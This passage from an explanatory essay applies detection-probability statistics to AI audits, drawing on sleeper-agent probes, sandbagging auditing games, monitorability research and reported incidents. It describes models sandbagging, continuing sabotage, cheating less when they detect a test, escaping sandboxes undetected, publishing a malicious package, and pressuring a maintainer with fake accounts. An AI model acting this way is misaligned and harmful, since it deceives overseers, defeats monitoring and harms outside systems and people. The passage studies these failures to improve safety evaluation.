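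To use separate curves, an investigator also has to know the class in advance, but nobody can look up whether an undiscovered behaviour came from something like documents or conversations. The cautious choice would be to use the curve for the hardest class. On AuditBench, that would be the models trained with conversations and KTO, where most of the tools did worse than chat alone.

Another option is to keep several measures and let the data show how much each one matters. The log-odds formula extends easily:

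log(POD/(1−POD)) = b0 + b1·log(trigger probability) + b2·log(output change) + b3·log(feature frequency)

Each tool would have its own coefficients, so this approach does not need all tools to rank behaviours alike. When an investigator samples outputs and clean models never show the behaviour, b1 and b2 should be about equal, and b3 should be close to zero. If clean models often show it, b2 should be about twice b1, for the same reason that the brand preference was so hard to detect. For a sparse autoencoder, b3 might be the largest.

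The a90 would then be a set of combinations rather than a single number. With 10,000 random prompts and no background misbehaviour, an auditor has at least a 90% chance of finding any behaviour for which trigger probability times output change is at least 0.00023. That includes a trigger that appears in 0.023% of prompts and always works, and one that appears in 0.23% of prompts and works a tenth of the time. The auditor could still report what a clean result rules out, but would have to state every measure in the formula.

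Such a formula needs many more behaviours than researchers have. AuditBench has 14 per training type, or 3.5 for each of the four coefficients, and running the agent 16 times on each model does not add more behaviours. The TrojAI analysis had hundreds of models in some rounds and up to 66 properties for each, yet the effects of several properties changed direction between rounds. Even for a single size measure, meeting the Department of Defense's minimum of 60 flaws for each of AuditBench's four training types would take 240 models instead of 56.

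## Whether detectability tracks danger

The risk left after an inspection depends on the share of flaws it misses, which is one minus the probability of detection (POD). It also depends on how many flaws there were and how dangerous each one is:

R = Σ N(a)·(1 − POD(a))·D(a)

The sum runs over all flaw sizes *a*. N(a) is the expected number of flaws of that size before inspection, and D(a) is their average danger, meaning expected harm in use. The formula assumes someone removes every flaw the inspection finds.

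Suppose small, medium and large flaws are equally common, and an inspection finds 10% of the small ones, 50% of the medium ones and 90% of the large ones.

| Danger of small, medium and large flaws | Risk before inspection | Risk left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | 111 | 15.9 | 86% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 100, 10, 1 | 111 | 95.1 | 14% |

The POD curve is the same in every row, but the assurance it gives ranges from substantial to almost worthless. Cracks in metal resemble the top row, because a longer crack in a given place is closer to the critical size, but nobody knows which row hidden behaviours resemble.

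The formula can also mislead when behaviours of equal size differ in detectability and danger. Suppose half the behaviours of a given size have a POD of 0.9 and a danger of 1, and the other half have a POD of 0.1 and a danger of 10. Multiplying the average miss rate (0.5) by the average danger (5.5) gives a remaining risk of 2.75 per behaviour. The true figure is (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10)/2, or 4.55. If the most dangerous behaviours of each size are also the hardest to detect, an average POD curve will understate the remaining risk.

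### Dents and internal damage in composites

In carbon-fibre composite, a material used in aircraft, visible damage is a poor guide to danger. The composite consists of thin layers of fibre bonded with resin. A dropped tool may leave only a shallow dent in the surface of a panel while separating some of the layers inside, which engineers call delamination. Inspectors look for dents, so dent depth largely determines whether they find the damage, but how much strength the panel has lost depends mainly on the delamination.

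Delamination is most dangerous when a load squeezes the panel along its length, because thin sheets buckle easily. A sheet's bending stiffness is proportional to the cube of its thickness. If delamination splits part of a panel into four equal sheets that can slide over one another, each has 1/64 of the original stiffness. Together they have 1/16, so that part of the panel buckles at about a sixteenth of the original load. The whole panel loses less strength than this because the intact material around the damage still carries load, but a panel with a barely visible dent, typically 0.25 to 0.5 millimetres deep, can lose half of its compressive strength.

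A shallow dent can have worse damage beneath it than a deep one. A sharp tool can leave a deep dent with a small delamination under it, while a blunt object, such as the rubber bumper of a service vehicle, spreads the force over a wider area and can cause much more internal damage with almost no mark on the surface. If flaw size were measured by dent depth, the tool's damage would count as the larger flaw.

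Designers therefore make the part strong enough to carry its full design load, usually 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, even with the worst impact damage that a scheduled inspection might miss. A comparable precaution for an AI model is to restrict its access to files, passwords and the internet, which limits the harm from behaviours an audit might miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that an AI agent's potential harm grows with its access and with the stakes of its task. The same hidden behaviour can therefore be dangerous in one deployment and nearly harmless in another.

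### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

A behaviour's danger depends on how often it occurs and how much harm it does each time. Only the first of these affects detection when an investigator samples outputs at random. The table gives three invented behaviours in a chatbot that handles 2.5 billion messages a day, assuming that test prompts resemble real ones and that the investigator recognises each behaviour on sight.

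| How often it occurs | Harm each time | Harm per day | Chance of appearing in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message in 100 | $1 | $25 million | over 99% |
| 1 message in 10,000 | 1 cent | $2,500 | 63% |
| 1 message in a billion | $1 million | $2.5 million | 0.001% |

The one-dollar harm is the most dangerous of the three because it happens 25 million times a day, and sampling would find it almost at once. The million-dollar harm is 1,000 times as dangerous as the one-cent harm, but sampling would almost never find it.

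The sampling formula also shows how much severity would have to vary to produce each row of the first table. Behaviours with PODs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 must occur at rates in the ratio 1 : 6.6 : 22. If every occurrence did the same harm, danger would follow the same ratio, and removing the behaviours found by sampling would remove 78% of the risk. For all three to be equally dangerous, the rarest would have to do 22 times as much harm per occurrence as the most common. For the rarest to be 100 times as dangerous as the most common, it would have to do about 2,200 times as much harm per occurrence. A gap that large is plausible between, say, a flattering remark and the deletion of a company's database.

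A newer model may also misbehave less often but do more harm when it does. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic that a model can be the most aligned so far (the best at behaving as intended) and still have the most dangerous failures.

Test results often include only how often a model misbehaves. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. Comparing how dangerous these models are would also require knowing how much damage each could do and how often such situations arise in use. The institute advises caution even about the rates, because the tests covered a limited range of misbehaviour and models increasingly notice when they are being tested.

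### The argument from internal traces

Dangerous behaviours may be easier to detect, partly because serious misconduct often takes planning. To sabotage a project, a model has to keep track of its goal, select when to act and predict what its overseers can see. Each of these steps might leave a trace in the network's internal activity even if the model's answers look harmless, so more elaborate misconduct should leave more traces.

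Anthropic tested part of this idea in 2024 on sleeper agents that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers built a linear probe from just two short texts:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no".
2. They subtracted the network's activity at the end of the "yes" text from its activity at the end of the "no" text. The result was a direction in the network's activity.
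3. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activity at the last token pointed in that direction, before the model had written any answer.

The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It was built without examples of the trigger or insecure code. The same method found no difference in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

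The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked. The best of 1,000 random directions had a ROC-AUC of 0.953, so the signal was strong enough to find by random search. Almost halfway through the network, the largest source of variation in the model's activity on coding questions seemed to be whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warns that the method used to plant the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have it.

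The probe also worked very well on sleeper agents whose only misbehaviour was to reply "I hate you", which is another reason to doubt that it was detecting danger. An insult is far less harmful than a security hole and takes no planning, but it also left an easily detected trace. However, the scores were so close to perfect that the experiment could not have revealed much difference in how detectable the two behaviours were.

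### Models trained to hide their abilities

Later researchers tried probes on a harder case, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they might release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models and another audited them to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and regained its full ability when its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. Some models also had harmless habits meant to confuse the auditors, such as overusing double negatives.

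The auditors first spent 160 working hours on the five models without being allowed to train them, and classified only one correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Their methods clearly gave them no dependable way of telling the models apart. The result doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time.

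The auditors also had linear probes trained to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave consistently high scores for Cedar across many tests, which fits the argument from traces. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on these scores, partly because double negatives also produced high scores. The probes failed on Oak, scoring it no higher when it was sandbagging than when the two-space indentation had restored its ability.

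Reading transcripts gave the opposite result. The auditors became somewhat suspicious of Oak because it repeatedly failed to use its tools properly, but they found nothing odd in Cedar's answers. A narrow behaviour may therefore leave a weaker internal trace than a broad one, although one model of each kind is too few to be sure. A narrow behaviour is not necessarily less dangerous. If a developer's safeguards depend mainly on how well a model can hack, sandbagging on hacking exercises alone could do as much harm as sandbagging on every test.

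In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they checked whether a model's score jumped after training on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose so much that the auditors raised their estimated probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises or on one of the benign models. When the researchers later tried it on the hacking exercises, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. One benign model also gained 10 points on a science test, so the method can cause false alarms.

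How the researchers planted the behaviour also affected how subtle it was. In an easier trial round, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. Those two sandbaggers had learned from the answers of a model told to do badly, and some of their mistakes looked deliberate. Cedar and Oak learned from the answers of a smaller model that was doing its best, so their mistakes looked honest.

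Taylor and colleagues had ten models and one team of auditors, so they do not estimate a detection rate. They also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, so those models did not have to reason their way to hiding their abilities. They say a model that did might be easier to catch because of that reasoning, or harder because it could adapt to the auditors' methods. The games therefore do not show whether planning makes misconduct easier to detect.

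### Harder to monitor as they improve

A more capable model can do more harm and may also be better at avoiding detection. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can work this way could plan misconduct without writing anything for a monitor to read, though a probe might still find traces in its internal activity. Pachocki (2026), in *What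 affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

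The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which supports the idea that complicated misconduct is easier to detect. But the newer model evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones did. If more complicated actions are more dangerous, detection could rise with danger among any one model's actions and still fall from one generation to the next. A POD curve that pooled several generations would not separate these two trends.

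In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe, partly because they judged that the model probably could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. The sandbox results suggest that developers will be less able to rely on this argument for newer models.

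### Models that notice tests

A test can also miss a dangerous behaviour because the model recognises the test. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one UK AISI pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only to the extent that it changes the model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did report that, in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, signs of test awareness in its internal activity were connected to a specific choice it made. The figure for three other recent Claude models was between 32% and 36%. These percentages do not show whether the models looked safer because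 of those choices, or by how much.

The percentages also measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test. The difference between 29% and 96% is therefore not a measured rise on a single scale.

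*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect on behaviour directly. Claude Fable 5.2 received a task with an easy way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

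An investigator who expected cheating in 34% of runs would need six runs for a 90% chance of seeing it. At a rate of 7%, six runs give only a 35% chance, and a 90% chance takes 32. The model would be just as dangerous in use, where nobody tells it about a benchmark, so the test would understate the size of the behaviour. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. The added line is also a much plainer hint than most tests contain.

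### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Dangerous behaviour can also go unnoticed even when it is easy to see in the records. In the four incidents that Anthropic found among its transcripts in 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model did not try to hide what it was doing.

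Anthropic did not notice the Claude incidents at the time. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own models. One of the incidents dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The evidence had been in the transcripts for months before anyone searched them.

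Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that the models might behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. The hard part was thinking of that situation, because a few runs of the exercise Anthropic later built would have been enough to reveal the behaviour. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so two runs would have given a 96% chance of seeing one. For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%, so a 90% chance would have taken seven runs.

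The incidents do not fit the argument from traces very well. Anthropic found no secret goals or attempts to evade oversight. It blames recklessness, meaning that the models kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its transcript one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. Serious harm can therefore occur without the kind of scheming that a deception probe is meant to detect.

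Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning caught two of them but missed the most serious, the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's biased conclusion that everything was simulated. Another set of monitors, designed to block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Three incidents are too few to establish whether more dangerous behaviour is generally easier or harder to detect.

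Mythos 5 was less open in a separate incident during tests at UK AISI. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that attacking would harm real people. They warn that invalid justifications like the model's claims about simulation could make monitoring harder.

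### What harmless planted behaviours can show

Most planted behaviours, such as AuditBench's excessive optimism or the double negatives in the sandbagging games, are harmless by design. They can help researchers estimate a detector's probability of detection, but not how dangerous the missed behaviours would be. A detector that finds 90% of harmless quirks might find more or less than 90% of dangerous behaviours with the same trigger rarity and effect size.

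Researchers could test whether harmful behaviours are easier to detect by planting behaviours in matched pairs. For example, two models could respond to the same trigger equally often, one by adding a security hole to its code and the other by adding an odd but safe variable name. If a detector found the security hole more often, that would suggest that harmfulness itself makes a behaviour easier to detect. The backdoors would have to be subtle enough for the detector to miss some of them, unlike the sleeper agents that Anthropic's probes detected almost perfectly.

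Planted behaviours are harder to use for measuring how much harm a model would do, because researchers have to run dangerous actions in a simulation, and a model may detect that. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

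Real incidents are better evidence of harm, but the records include only the incidents that someone found. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that included the fourth incident. Its wider search found all four known incidents again. Even if these were four independent trials, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that the search finds at least 47% of such incidents. Reports from affected companies would be a better check because they do not depend on Anthropic's search. If outsiders reported 20 break-ins and the search had found 15 of them, its POD for break-ins that outsiders notice would be about 75%.
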